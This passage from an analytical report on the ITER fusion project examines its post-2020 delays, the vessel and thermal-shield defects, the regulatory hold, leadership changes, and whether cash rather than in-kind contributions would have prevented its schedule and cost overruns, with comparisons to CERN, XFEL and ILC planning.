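An anthropologist with no such personal dispute heard some of the same complaints. *Suspending failure* (Alexander, 2022) draws on long conversations with current and former staff between 2020 and 2022. ITER's communications department arranged the first interviews, mostly with senior people who had been there a long time, who then recommended others. Many interviewees described stress, professional worries that nobody listened to, and departments working in isolation. Many also blamed the fragmented, hierarchical system for delays and technical problems. One former employee thought the organization aimed its upbeat accounts at its own staff as much as at outsiders.

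Managers repeated the slogan "One ITER! One team!", and some parents feared their bosses' disapproval if they didn't send their children to the international school near the site. Alexander didn't measure how common these views were. But her first contacts came through the organization, which makes it harder to dismiss her account as the complaints of disgruntled former employees.

These accounts suggest that Bigot did more to speed up decisions between the central organization and the agencies than to reduce the fear of speaking up. Claessens's sources complained of silenced staff and an inner circle, much as Motojima's critics had. A stronger director-general could settle months-long arguments, but he also needed people who would tell him when he was wrong. Neither the board nor the reserve fund protected engineers who did so.

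Claessens also alleged that managers had planned to lower two damaged vessel sectors into the assembly pit, where repairs would be very difficult, to avoid missing a milestone. The French nuclear regulator stopped assembly in January 2022. Bigot died in office on 14 May that year, and his deputy, Eisuke Tada, took over while the Council looked for a successor, according to ITER China (2022).

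## Why did the project slip again after 2020?

ITER would have missed its 2025 date for first plasma even if no parts had been defective. Its leaders first warned that it would miss the date in 2020, according to Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks* (2023), and by then some of the largest components were years late. In February 2017 Bernard Bigot, then director-general, told American officials that the project was on schedule. His timetable called for one of the big magnet coils to be ready to ship that month and a vacuum vessel sector to be ready by the end of the year. The factories finished the coil in January 2020 and the sector in April 2020, Scientific American's *World’s Largest Fusion Project Is in Big Trouble, New Documents Reveal* reports.

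The pandemic then slowed manufacturing and shipping. Alain Bécoulet, the head of engineering, estimated that it delayed the project by about 20 months. He said in Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn’t clear* (2022) that when his staff tried to book transport for a vessel sector, shippers told them no boat would be free for six months to a year and the price would be ten times what they expected. A European Commission official told the European Parliament in February 2022 that completion would be at least 17 months late. He blamed the difficulty of making one-of-a-kind components and shortfalls in several members' contributions.

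The central organization had also estimated a 17-month delay in November 2021 but kept the estimate private. By June 2022 its estimate had grown to about 35 months. These numbers became public only because Charles Seife, who wrote the Scientific American article, sued for documents under the US Freedom of Information Act. A 35-month delay would have put first plasma in late 2028, the year the US Department of Energy had considered likely in 2016. The Council rejected the revised schedule. Tim Luce, ITER's head of science and operation, told Physics Today that the defects would have made the new schedule obsolete immediately.

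### Vessel sectors with misshapen edges

Each vacuum vessel sector consists of four segments that a factory machines separately and then welds together. The heat of welding distorts the steel. On the first three sectors to reach France, all from South Korea, the distortion exceeded the specified limit in several places, according to ITER's *Key components to be repaired*. The distortion changed the shape of the bevelled edges where welders will join one sector to the next.

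Those edges have to be accurate because automated machines will weld them inside a narrow gap, and the machines can't easily adjust to an edge that varies in thickness. *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues*, by Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and other engineers at the central organization, also describes places where the tools would have collided with the vessel.

Hyundai had made the sectors for the Korean domestic agency from the central organization's drawings, and the central organization took delivery of them. Neither ITER nor Noh and colleagues explain how sectors outside the limit passed inspection. The project may have accepted them hoping to correct them later, since assembly was already late and refusing them would have left no vessel to assemble.

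Accounts differ on when the fault was discovered and what caused it. Physics Today dates the discovery to 2020, the year the first sector arrived, and in 2022 it attributed the fault to damage in transit. Noh and colleagues date the discovery to 2022, and ITER attributes the fault to welding. The welding explanation is more convincing because the engineers' main lesson is that a factory should machine the edges last, which would not prevent damage during shipping.

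The project knew about the bad edges by January 2022 at the latest, when the French nuclear regulator objected to them. Yet in May a crew lowered the first complete sector module into the assembly pit with its edges uncorrected. Bécoulet had described small adjustments for imperfect dimensions as a normal part of fitting sectors together. Hoping to limit the delay, engineers were considering either cutting each splice plate, the piece of steel that bridges the gap between two sectors, to fit the sectors' irregular edges, or repairing the edges in the pit. But a detailed study found that workers would have little access to the edges in the pit, that repair tools could hit the thermal shield, and that the area would be hard to keep clean.

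This sequence partly matches Michel Claessens's claim that managers planned to lower damaged sectors to avoid missing a milestone, but it doesn't establish their motive. In any case, the serious mistake with the vessel came after the damage was detected, when the project underestimated how hard the repair would be.

Sending the sectors back to a factory wasn't feasible, so engineers designed portable milling machines that clamp onto them. The engineers first scanned the edges and built a computer model accurate to a tenth of a millimetre. Welders then added metal where an edge had too little, and the milling machines cut the edge to its final shape. In the worst places, the added metal went through the full 60-millimetre thickness of the plate. The engineers kept the added metal to a minimum because each new weld could distort the sector again.

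By mid-2025 they had repaired four sectors and were working on two more. South Korea made only four sectors, so at least two of those six were European. According to World Nuclear News, Marc Lachaise, the director of Fusion for Energy, says Europe built on the lessons the Korean agency had learned. The European sectors evidently still needed work at the edges, though some of that work may have been to match them to their neighbours rather than to correct errors.

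It is unclear who paid for these repairs. The agencies that supplied the parts would seem to be liable, because a part that departs from its drawings has a manufacturing fault. But the first Korean sector arrived in 2020. If its warranty lasted two years, like the one in the American diagnostics arrangement, the Korean agency's duty to repair it could have expired in 2022, before the central organization had chosen a remedy.

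### Cracks in the cooling pipes

The fault in the thermal shield was much harder to see. Its panels carry about 23 kilometres of thin cooling pipe, welded on at intervals. Bending the pipe and welding it on left stresses in the steel. Workers then cleaned the panels with hydrochloric acid and coated them with nickel before plating them with silver to reduce the heat they radiate. Chlorine residues remained in tiny pockets near the welds. Stressed stainless steel can crack slowly when exposed to chlorides, a process called stress corrosion cracking. In the worst places, the cracks went all the way through the pipe wall, which was about two millimetres thick.

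An earlier leak had led staff to examine more than 300 panels, according to ITER. In late 2021, helium tests found three more leaks, on a part that had arrived about a year and a half earlier. All three were in pipes around the ports at the middle of the vessel, which make up only about one kilometre of the piping. Metallurgists then cut up pipes from other panels to see whether the problem was limited to that area. In September 2022 they found cracks in those pipes too, mostly less than 0.3 millimetres deep.

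Pietro Barabaschi, by then director-general, decided to replace all the pipes, including those on the module already in the pit. None of the pipes with shallower cracks had leaked, but workers can hardly reach the shield once the machine is complete. "When you find three instances of cracks, it is a red alarm," he said in remarks that the American Nuclear Society published. His decision also settled the argument over the vessel, because the module had to come out for its shield and engineers could then repair its edges outside the pit.

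Under the 2006 allocation, South Korea was responsible for the thermal shield. ITER doesn't name the manufacturer in its account of the defect, and it attributes the fault mainly to the design of the pipe attachments, which made it impossible to wash away all the chloride. The central organization was responsible for the technical requirements and for accepting the finished part. It was still running acceptance tests on site when it found the three leaks.

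A leak test at the factory would probably not have found these cracks, because it can only detect a hole that already exists. Inspectors had a better chance of catching another fault in the same panels, because they could have measured the silver coating when the panels were new. The coating was supposed to be more than five micrometres thick, but on some panels it was only a few. Customs inspectors examined some panels on their way to the repairer, and those panels then stood in damp air at a port and developed spots of corrosion. Engineers discovered the thin coating afterwards, during the repairs. They eventually had the silver removed and the steel polished, which keeps out heat almost as well.

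The central organization hired INOX-CVA, a company in India, to strip off the pipes, cut away two millimetres of the panel beneath them, and weld on new pipes of a more resistant steel. It also ordered two replacements in case the repairs failed. Because the organization placed the contract itself, it first paid for the work from the cash budget that all seven members fund. It is unclear whether South Korea later reimbursed any of the money, and a warranty against manufacturing faults might not cover a weakness in the design. Laban Coblentz, ITER's head of communications, told Scientific American that the shield was "not a high-cost component in ITER terms". Taking apart the module to reach the shield was expected to delay the project by about three years.

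### Would a single buyer have caught the faults?

A single buyer using the same thermal shield design would have received the same cracked pipes. Chloride attacked the stressed steel, and the lessons that Noh and colleagues draw concern plating, steel grades and the order of machining, which have little to do with who held the contract. The vessel evidence also suggests that the contract holder mattered little, since Korean and Italian factories worked for different agencies and sectors from both needed repair.

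Divided responsibility may still have weakened inspection. If the engineers who had to join the sectors had controlled the factories, they might have insisted on machining the edges last or measuring the silver. A domestic agency had less reason to pay for such steps. This explanation is plausible, but the engineers' account does not confirm it.

Direct supervision did not prevent problems either. In March 2023 the French regulator found that someone had falsified the qualifications of some welders employed by a vendor at ITER. These welders worked much closer to ITER's headquarters than Hyundai's did. The central organization banned the vendor from the site and had to review all the work in question.

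A single buyer could have helped most with the vessel, by measuring the first finished sector and stopping work on the others until the factory changed its methods. ITER received three sectors before it decided to repair any. But a single buyer already two or three years behind schedule might also have kept the factory working and dealt with the edges on site.

### The regulator stops the assembly

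France's nuclear safety authority, the ASN, ordered a halt to assembly of the vessel in late January 2022. It was concerned about the misaligned edges, and in 2021 it had told the central organization that its nuclear-grade welding procedure was not yet satisfactory.

Its other objections were about the whole building. It considered the planned concrete shielding inadequate to protect staff from radiation once the machine was running. More concrete would add weight, but the foundation, which rests on pads that absorb earthquakes, could carry no more than 140,000 tonnes. The central organization therefore had to improve the shielding without exceeding that limit.

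Bécoulet thought the organization had caused part of the trouble by being too thorough. The regulator had asked for limits and safety margins, but ITER had sent a highly detailed three-dimensional model. The design was still changing, and each change raised new questions. "We are trapped by giving too many details," he told Physics Today. Coblentz later blamed "excessive conservatism" for the impasse. He suggested running the machine at low power and measuring the radiation before moving to high power.

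Both men were defending the organization that had failed to satisfy the regulator. A regulator can't approve shielding based on a design that is still changing, and this design was still changing partly because so many parties were working on it. The in-kind arrangement probably made matters worse here, although the central organization was responsible for the safety case.

Bécoulet expected the ASN to lift the hold by early autumn of 2022. In late June 2023 an ASN spokesperson said ITER had still not answered the authority's questions satisfactorily. The order evidently allowed some work, since the crew lowered a module into the pit four months after the order. They could lift a module out again, but two sectors are much harder to separate once welded together.

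The hold probably added little delay while the repairs lasted, because nobody could have welded the misshapen edges anyway. It is unclear when and on what terms the hold ended. Relations with the regulator, now called the Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection, seem to have improved. In June 2026 the Council welcomed the regulator's agreement to exempt the vessel from French rules on pressure equipment. The ITER Organization expects the exemption to save time and money.

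### From Bigot to Barabaschi

Bigot died in May 2022. That same month, the first module went into the pit and a preliminary analysis identified corrosion as the likely cause of the leaks. Coblentz called the months that followed a "rather traumatic transition in leadership". Barabaschi took over later that year.

Barabaschi had been acting director of Fusion for Energy in 2015, so he had experience of running an agency that was waiting for France to finish a design. That agency was in trouble again by the time he moved. Most of its 440 employees went on strike for half a day after an inquiry found no direct link between job pressures and a colleague's suicide in 2021. Its director told the European Parliament that the volume of work had doubled since 2016, from €500 million to €1 billion a year, and that a survey had identified excessive workload as a risk to staff.

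In June 2023, on Barabaschi's recommendation, the Council appointed Sergio Orlandi to lead construction and made Bécoulet chief scientist, according to Destimed's *32e Conseil Iter* (2023). IFPiLM's *ITER Council presents updated project baseline* (2024) reports that a year later the Council endorsed preparations for a "fully matrixed organization by 2025". In a matrix organization, engineers belong to a specialist department, which lends them to the construction projects that need them. This can spread scarce specialists more evenly, a sensible aim at ITER, which had long been short of integration engineers, but it has the drawback of giving each engineer two bosses.

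The main change to quality control was to test more before installation. The 2016 plan did not include cooling the toroidal field coils to their operating temperature before installing them. ITER has since built a facility on site to do this. One 330-tonne coil has been cooled there to minus 269 degrees and carried 34,000 amperes, half its operating current, according to TecnoAndroid's *ITER, magnete da 330 tonnellate supera il test a -269 gradi*. These tests take time, but a faulty coil is far easier to repair in a test hall than in a closed machine, as the problems with the thermal shield had just shown.

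Barabaschi's organization contracted for the thermal shield repairs directly instead of waiting for a domestic agency to hire a contractor. ITER reports that it started with two of the nine sets of panels and ordered the repair of three more after those went well.

He was more open about the defects than about the schedule. ITER announced the defects in late November 2022, within months of his taking office, though staff had first detected the leaks about a year earlier. "There is no scandal here," he said. "Such things happen." ITER also published detailed explanations of the causes, partly to help other fusion projects avoid similar defects.

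As late as July 2022, before Barabaschi arrived, ITER's website still gave December 2025 as the start date. An asterisk later appeared beside the date, and then the date disappeared. Under Barabaschi, the organization refused to release its internal estimates or any new date until it had a complete plan. Coblentz said none of the numbers was "official or reliable". That was a fair reason not to announce a new target, especially since the official date in the 2016 plan had left no time for problems. But it was a weaker reason to withhold the 35-month estimate, because ITER could have told the members' taxpayers that it was provisional.

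It is difficult to judge whether staff now find it easier to raise problems. Robert Winkel, ITER's expert on beryllium, a toxic metal meant to line the vessel, resigned in March 2022 and said that supervisors had ignored his advice on protecting workers. By the summer of 2023 the project had replaced beryllium with tungsten. Luce said workers' exposure had contributed to the decision, but that the main reason was to make ITER more relevant to commercial power plants.

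### Why the new plan starts with a more complete machine

Under the 2016 plan, a brief first-plasma test would have come before a two-year pause to install the remaining components and heating systems. The repairs undermined the reasoning for this sequence, because if the vessel was going to be years late anyway, the project could use the time to prepare parts it had planned to install later and would not have to reopen the machine so soon. Barabaschi made this argument when he announced the repairs, saying the project could "reorganise and increase the experimental content" of its operations and still reach full power with minimum delay, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER to replace 23km of cooling pipes on thermal shield panels*.

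The central organization, the domestic agencies and outside experts worked out the plan together. By June 2023 they were trying to recover time lost to the pandemic and to late components, finish the repair contracts, reach agreement with the regulator, and fit in the cold tests and the change to tungsten. They also wanted a more ambitious first campaign, which they called an "augmented first plasma". Luce said the aim was to keep tritium experiments as close as possible to the old date of 2035. The plan Barabaschi presented to the Council in June 2024 scheduled them for 2039.

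Under the new sequence, engineers will learn later whether the whole machine works, and more equipment will be in the way if it doesn't. The plan's supporters mention this drawback less often. An early first plasma, even if symbolic, would have tested the vessel, magnets and power supplies together before the project had installed everything else. The cold tests reduce the risk for individual coils but can't show how all of them behave together. Still, after a module had to come out of the pit because of faults that staff could have dealt with beforehand, managers understandably preferred to spend the time testing parts.

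It is unclear whether the Council has formally approved the plan it now calls Baseline 2024. Either way, the governments evidently use it to set budgets and judge performance. The budget the Council passed for 2025 already conformed to the "proposed updated baseline" (ITER, 2024). The Council's next regular meeting is due in November 2026.

### Six modules in the pit

A crew removed the first module in July 2023, and reassembly of repaired modules began in September 2024. The first repaired module went into the pit in April 2025, which left the project with one module in place, as it had in May 2022.

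Progress has been much faster since. A Chinese-led consortium installed the second module in June 2025, about six weeks early (ITER, 2025). World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that the sixth followed on 28 July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule. The lift took 30 hours and involved more than 100 people. Jens Reich, who manages the assembly, attributes the pace to repetition and describes the work as a "semi-industrial approach".

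The last vessel sector reached the site on 2 October 2026, according to OKdiario's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026). The seventh module is due in the pit in early December, and the last in mid-2027, about half a year sooner than planned. 24 Канал reports that engineers have finished repairing the sectors' edges, which took three years.

ITER (2025) also reported favourable figures. Its schedule and cost indices were both above 1.0 in 2024 and 2025, meaning that work was slightly ahead of the new baseline and had cost slightly less than expected. These figures warrant some caution, because the project also met its milestones on time in the first years of the 2016 plan, while a coil and a vessel sector it would soon need were falling years behind. This time the main parts of the core are already on site, so late manufacturing can't delay the remaining modules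 in the same way.

Repairs also continue beneath the modules, where the thermal shield lining the lower part of the cryostat needs new pipes. ITER expects that work to last until early 2027. Once all nine modules are in place, welders will start joining the sectors along their repaired edges.

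## Would cash contributions have prevented the delays?

Cash contributions would probably have shortened ITER's arguments over design changes. But the members would still have signed the treaty with an unfinished design, and a project funded in cash might have suffered even more from cuts in national budgets.

Whether cash would have prevented the delays depends largely on the conditions governments would have attached to it. In the simplest arrangement, each member pays its share into one budget, and the central organization buys the machine from whichever factories make the best offers. Governments don't always accept those terms. The European Space Agency guarantees each member state industrial contracts in proportion to what it pays, a rule called *juste retour* (fair return). *Revised ILC Project Implementation Planning* (Foster, Carlile and colleagues, 2015), a plan for a proposed particle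 accelerator called the International Linear Collider (ILC), says that a strict version of this rule inevitably raises costs, because the cheapest qualified bid doesn't always win.

If ITER's members had paid cash but insisted on a fair share of the work for their own industries, the central organization might still have had to order vessel sectors from both Europe and South Korea, but it would have held both contracts.

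### Causes that came from in-kind supply

The total cost of duplicating production, as the members did for the superconducting cable and the vacuum vessel, is unknown, but the American project gives a partial figure. In 2014 GAO reported that the US Department of Energy had saved about $120 million by pooling purchases. For example, the central organization agreed to buy piping for the American cooling water and vacuum systems, and Europe agreed to buy all the cable trays for American components. The department saved another $43 million by transferring work to the central organization or exchanging it with other members.

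These savings total $163 million, about 4% of the American estimate at the time. The department calculated them itself and included future costs it expected to avoid. The savings cover only the work that members agreed to pool or exchange, so the full cost of buying separately was probably higher.

The effect of cash contributions on delays at the interfaces is harder to estimate. A central organization that employed all the designers could have insisted on getting the data for the tokamak building sooner. But some of the equipment had not been designed yet, so this would probably have prevented only part of the building complex's 23-month delay.

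Cash would have helped most with disputes over payment, such as the six-year argument that Bernard Bigot described. With its own money, the central organization could have ordered the change and paid the factory. The supplier would still have bargained, but nobody would have had to wait for a national government to find the money. Bigot's reserve fund later gave the central organization some of this freedom while the members still contributed in kind. The members could have created such a fund in 2006, so fixing this part of the problem did not require a switch to cash.

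### Causes that came from sharing the project among governments

ITER already has a cash budget, which pays for the central organization's staff and for assembly, and governments restricted that too. Their limits led to the staged plan of 2016, which moved the start of deuterium-tritium operation from 2032 to 2035.

Under the in-kind system, a government that cuts its spending mainly delays its own components, although other members may have to wait for them. If it cut a cash contribution instead, the central organization would have to choose which contracts to postpone. Managers could then protect the most urgent work, which they can't do now, but they might also have to slow factories in several countries because one parliament had passed a smaller budget.

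The Council would probably also have kept waiting for unanimity. Governments paying cash could have negotiated the same compromise over the 2010 schedule and demanded the same share of senior posts.

In *The future of ITER*, a letter to *Physics Today*, John Heinrich (2015), who had worked on prototype magnet coils for tokamaks, blamed the failure on poor programme management. He complained that ITER lacked well-defined specifications, effective control of changes, clear lines of authority, and a manager who could make prompt decisions. The letter is an outsider's opinion rather than evidence. Still, a single buyer would also need all of these things, and cash contributions would directly provide only some of the authority.

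### Causes that any buyer would have faced

By a later American estimate, the design was less than half finished when the members signed the treaty. In 2007, an international review found that it needed extensive changes. This significantly delayed the specifications for American hardware, according to GAO, and the delay raised the hardware's estimated cost.

The first cost estimate, about $5 billion in 2002 dollars, was no firmer than the design. The negotiators had used it to divide the work among the members. The Department of Energy did not consider it comparable to an estimate for one of its own construction projects. A single buyer would have started with the same drawings and estimate, and would have learned the real prices when factories submitted their bids.

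A single buyer would also have faced the pandemic, the thermal shield repairs and higher prices for raw materials. Adding the 20 months attributed to the pandemic to the three years expected for the repairs would overstate the total delay, because these delays overlapped with each other and with those of components that were already late.

Some causes of delay also made others worse. As an invented example, suppose an unfinished design needs 100 changes and a finished one needs 20. Each change takes four months to settle through the domestic agencies, but one month if a single buyer holds the contracts.

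| Invented case | Changes | Months per change | Total months of negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished design, in-kind supply | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Unfinished design, single buyer | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Finished design, in-kind supply | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Finished design, single buyer | 20 | 1 | 20 |

Many of these negotiations would run at the same time, so the totals measure effort rather than delay. Compared with the first case, a single buyer saves 300 months and a finished design saves 320. Doing both saves only 380, because the two remedies eliminate many of the same months. It therefore makes little sense to attribute a fixed percentage of ITER's delay to in-kind supply. No published review appears to have separated the effect of in-kind supply from that of the unfinished design.

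In April 2014 the official schedule still had operation with deuterium and tritium starting in 2027, according to GAO. The date is now 2039, and the 12-year delay can be roughly divided by period. Bigot's staff added about five years when they replaced the old schedule with one based on the actual work. That increase reflects years of disputes with the agencies, but also the redesign and the optimistic date that the members had negotiated. Another three years came mostly from the members' budget limits. The last four followed the pandemic, the defects and late manufacturing.

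Cash contributions might have prevented part of the first five years of delay, and a buyer with direct control of the factories might have reduced some manufacturing delays. There is much less reason to think cash would have prevented the three years of delay caused by budget limits.

### How the American estimate grew by almost $3 billion

In 2006 the Department of Energy planned to spend $1.122 billion on the American contribution to construction and to complete it in 2013. By August 2013, before the United States had finished delivering any of its 12 hardware components, the department expected to spend $3.915 billion and finish in 2033.

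The department first raised the estimate in 2008, to between $1.45 billion and $2.2 billion. GAO attributes this increase to more developed designs, exchange rates and commodity prices, the 2007 design review, and extra money for risks, but doesn't give separate amounts for each. It does give separate amounts for the second increase, measured from the top of the 2008 range.

| Reason for the change since 2008 | Millions of dollars |
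|---|---|
| More complete hardware designs and better price estimates from industry | +770 |
| Contingency for risks, including those of a longer schedule | +681 |
| International delays and limits on American funding | +544 |
| Larger cash payments to the central organization | +348 |
| Extra hardware that the United States agreed to supply | +39 |
| Removal of a 2008 allowance for poorly understood risks | −667 |
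| Total | +1,715 |

The old allowance and the new contingency were both for things that might go wrong, so they nearly cancel out. The largest remaining item is hardware, at $770 million, or about 45% of the increase. Most of that probably resulted from the unfinished design, because the department was discovering what its components would cost.

A central buyer would have made the same discovery, but it might have found cheaper factories. In 2016 the central organization extrapolated from European costs to estimate the cost of the whole project, and one eleventh of that estimate is about €1.6 billion to €2 billion. This is far less than the American estimate, even after subtracting the American contingency of $928 million. The two estimates cover different work and different years, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the central organization's remark that American contracts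 cost much more. The United States might have saved money by paying cash and letting more of the work go to foreign factories.

GAO does not say how much of the $544 million for delays came from the international schedule and how much from American funding. Even if in-kind supply caused all of it, that would be less than a third of the cost increase since 2008. The share caused by in-kind supply could be higher, though, because some of the hardware may also have become more expensive when engineers changed it to fit other members' components.

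The cash part of the American contribution also grew, by $348 million. Of this, $169 million was for an increase in the central organization's construction budget that the members had already approved. The other $179 million was for a possible further increase of €1 billion and for higher staff costs. Late components may have caused some of this growth by keeping the central organization's staff employed for longer, but paying cash did not protect the United States from rising costs.

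### A 20-year slip in one country's schedule

The American completion date slipped much further than ITER's own milestones. In 2008 the department expected first plasma in 2016 and the end of its contribution a year later. By 2013 it expected first plasma in 2023 but did not plan to finish contributing until 2033, ten years later.

The main reason was probably the department's plan to spend a flat $225 million a year, starting in fiscal year 2015. It had spent $541 million by June 2013, which left about $3.4 billion. Spending the rest at $225 million a year would take 15 years, and the annual sum also had to cover American contributions to ITER's operation. Officials told GAO that the plan had created a long and inefficient schedule, with gaps between the design and manufacture of some systems.

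Six of the ten experts the auditors interviewed recommended varying the annual amount instead. Some thought spending more in the early years and less later could save hundreds of millions of dollars. Department officials agreed that this could shorten the schedule and cut costs, but they were also trying to protect the rest of American fusion research. ITER's share of the national fusion budget had already risen from about 22% in fiscal year 2011 to 40% in 2014.

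For 2015 the US Department of Energy requested only $150 million, enough to meet its commitments for the year but not the milestones in the official international schedule. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the appropriations subcommittee responsible for the department, was trying to end American participation, as AIP's FYI reported in *Report Reviews Challenges to US ITER Program* (2014). Congress would also have had to approve a cash contribution.

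All of these figures are forecasts. GAO considered the department's estimate well documented but only partly credible. Nobody had prepared an independent estimate, and the department had not tested how the total would change if its most expensive component, the cooling water system, cost more or less than expected. The department's internal reviewers thought $4 billion to $6.5 billion was more likely, although four of the ten experts found that range too high.

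The United States negotiated a cost cap for each item of extra hardware it accepted after 2008, and the central organization agreed to pay anything above the cap. The work was still in kind, but all seven members shared the risk of an overrun. The members could have used such caps more widely without moving to a cash system.

### How other research facilities pay

The particle physics laboratory CERN uses both cash and in-kind contributions. It builds accelerators such as the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), its largest, mainly with cash from its member states, supplemented by contributions from other countries. The detectors that record particle collisions are separate projects, and the participating institutes build them mostly in kind, according to Wells (2022) in *Organization and governance of the large LHC experimental collaborations*.

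Herwig Schopper, who was CERN's director-general when the Council approved LEP in 1981, traces this division to that project, an earlier accelerator in the LHC's tunnel, in *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015). The Council required him to build LEP within CERN's fixed total budget, whatever went wrong. Managers closed other research programmes, moved about a third of the staff to LEP, and borrowed from the pension fund to cover the most expensive years. Their slogan, "time is our contingency", meant that they would deal with problems by extending the schedule rather than exceeding the budget.

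CERN's managers could move money between construction and operation without asking the Council each time. ITER's directors-general had no such freedom over the members' components. But even with cash contributions, LEP was delayed by about a year when water broke into the tunnel during excavation. The LHC later needed a bank loan, and CERN had to use its regular budget to pay for the consequences of an accident.

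The LEP detectors together cost about €500 million, of which CERN paid about 15%. Much of the rest came in kind, because most countries wanted their own factories to make the components. The collaborations that built the detectors had no legal identity or chief executive and made decisions by consensus. Their central management was formally weaker than ITER's, yet Schopper says that detector projects run this way have kept to their schedules and budgets.

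CERN did have some control. It could refuse proposals, and it appointed a technical coordinator for each experiment. Funding agencies reviewed the finances, and the participants paid cash into a common fund. The scientists who supplied the parts also needed a working detector for their own research, whereas ITER's domestic agencies exist to deliver components.

Schopper was praising a system he had helped create, and he does not support his claim by comparing planned dates and costs with actual ones. The slogan about time also suggests that CERN's accelerator schedules, at least, were flexible.

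The European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, had many contributors and a strong host. Prat (2012), who coordinated the project's in-kind contributions, listed 77 from 21 institutes in 12 countries and put the construction cost at €1.147 billion in 2005 prices. The German laboratory DESY was responsible for about half the budget, led the technical design, and effectively worked as the contractor for the accelerator, according to Foster and colleagues. At ITER, by contrast, the central organization controlled the overall design, while Europe's agency had the largest budget.

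The XFEL could also use technology that laboratories had been developing since the 1990s. *The International Linear Collider. A European Perspective* (2019) reports that the XFEL performed well enough for new X-ray sources in the United States and China to adopt the technology. The paper promotes a collider based on the same technology, and the technical performance it praises is little evidence of whether the XFEL project kept to its budget.

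| Project | How members paid | Who led the design | Readiness at the start | Result against plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Mostly in kind; common cash fund of about 11% of hardware | Central organization, but each package needed an agency's agreement | Design about 40% complete, by a later American estimate | Deuterium-tritium operation due in 2039, compared with 2027 in the 2014 schedule |
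| CERN's accelerators | Mainly cash | CERN | CERN usually built prototypes of difficult parts before ordering them | LEP about a year late but within CERN's total budget; no LHC comparison from Schopper |
| LEP detectors | CERN paid about 15%; much of the rest in kind; common cash fund of unstated size | Each collaboration, by consensus | No figure from Schopper | On time and within budget, according to Schopper |
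| European XFEL | 77 in-kind contributions; DESY responsible for about half the budget | DESY | Technology under development since the 1990s | Strong technical performance; Prat wrote before completion |

The European Spallation Source, a neutron research facility in Sweden, also relies on contributions in kind, though its host countries pay half of the construction cost. In its notes on lessons learnt, the facility describes such contributions as somewhat "stochastic", meaning that chance affects how they turn out, and recommends constant contact between the central site and its partners so that managers know the real schedule. Lari, Merminga and Rowe describe how Fermilab, an American laboratory, has written common procedures for schedule, risk and quality control for its partners' contributions to a new accelerator. Neither account shows how much delay these methods prevent.

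This comparison is too small and uneven to measure how much in-kind supply harmed ITER. The LEP detectors together cost a small fraction of what ITER does. The XFEL's accelerator contains about 80 similar cold modules, so its builders could learn through repetition. CERN and DESY were also established laboratories with experienced staff. The comparison also leaves out cancelled projects such as the Superconducting Super Collider, an American accelerator that Congress stopped in 1993 even though a single country was in charge.

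The cases are more useful against sweeping claims. If Schopper is right about the detectors, in-kind contributions can work even without a powerful director. The flooding of the LEP tunnel shows that a project funded in cash can also run late.

### What the linear collider's planners concluded

*Governance of the International Linear Collider Project* (Foster, Barish and colleagues, 2010) compared ITER with the XFEL, the European Spallation Source, FAIR and two telescope projects. The collider's planners expected most contributions to be in kind, but they recommended a common cash fund of at least 20%, compared with the 12% they reported for ITER. They warned that delays and extra costs were highly likely if the fund was too small.

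Raising the common fund's share from 12% to 20% would have moved ITER hardware worth about 240,000 units of account (roughly €375 million at the 2010 rate) into the fund. The negotiators had valued the main vacuum vessel at about 124,000 units, so a fund of the recommended size could have covered the whole vessel at that value, with money left for other components that had many interfaces. The real price would have been higher, as the later order from Hyundai showed, but the central organization would have held the contracts from the start.

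The planners also tried to settle in advance who would pay for overruns. In the 2010 proposal, each country would pay for increases in the cost of its own component up to an agreed ceiling, such as 25%. For larger increases, a standing board could ask the Council to release money from a central reserve of up to 10% of the project's cost. The 2015 plan added that the central team would pay for any design change it requested.

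Foster and colleagues also drew lessons from ITER's Council and its weak director-general. They recommended majority voting, with financial decisions requiring a majority of both contributions and member states. They also recommended giving the director-general authority to act without repeatedly returning to the Council. They warned against schedules that everyone inside a project knows are impossible, because managers need to be able to admit a delay in order to plan for it.

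They suggested dividing the work by giving members complete systems. One country might supply a whole damping ring, which prepares a particle beam for the main accelerator. This leaves fewer interfaces, and the supplier remains responsible for making the system work. Smaller packages are easier for smaller contributors to afford, but they leave the central team with more integration work and more of the risk.

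The planners also proposed bringing some competition into in-kind supply. Suppose a member has agreed to contribute 100 units. Under ITER's system, it receives packages worth about that much. Under the ILC proposal, it would bid for packages worth perhaps 250, and the project's managers would compare its bids with other members' and choose 100 units' worth. A country that especially wanted a package could offer to accept less credit for it than the official estimate. The system would work much like a cash budget with a guaranteed fair return if every member bid for everything, and would be ordinary in-kind supply if each bid only for its minimum.

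The ILC hasn't been built, so nobody has tested these rules on it. *The International Linear Collider Technical Design Report* (Adolphsen, Barone et al., 2013) described a machine that needed only site-specific engineering before construction could start, so the lack of a finished design was not the main obstacle. *Proposal for the ILC Preparatory Laboratory (Pre-lab)* (2021) planned a small central office in Japan, with laboratories around the world doing the technical work in kind. The director and other managers would receive their salaries from a common cash fund to keep them neutral.

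That plan set out detailed rules for dividing the work, but governments had not agreed to pay for it. *The International Linear Collider* (2022) quotes a supporter of the project who doubted that the Japanese public would accept spending about $200 million on preparation without a clear prospect of other countries sharing the full cost.

*The Linear Collider Facility (LCF) at CERN* (2025), a later proposal, still relies on in-kind contributions. It presents the collider's suitability for significant contributions of this kind as an advantage, partly because factories in different regions could make the components. In 2015, Foster and colleagues assumed that governments would contribute more willingly to a foreign project if they could spend the money at home.

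## What did the members gain from the in-kind model?

Contributing components let ITER's members spend much of their money at home and gave their own companies practice in building fusion hardware. Without those benefits, some members might never have joined. The evidence is mixed for the claim by the model's defenders that it also makes members less likely to leave. The treaty probably did more than in-kind supply to keep the United States in, and a member could stay without paying on time.

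### Money spent at home

The preference for spending at home is older than the treaty. In 1989, when the project had four partners, a working group compared ways of dividing the engineering design work. The options ranged from a strong central team that would put contracts out to open tender to a decentralized arrangement in which each partner might supply a quarter of the modules of every component. The European Community had used central tendering for JET, its large tokamak in England, and considered it more efficient. But according to *The ways and means of ITER* (Åberg, 2021), a history of the early negotiations, the other partners seem to have wanted less money to cross their borders.

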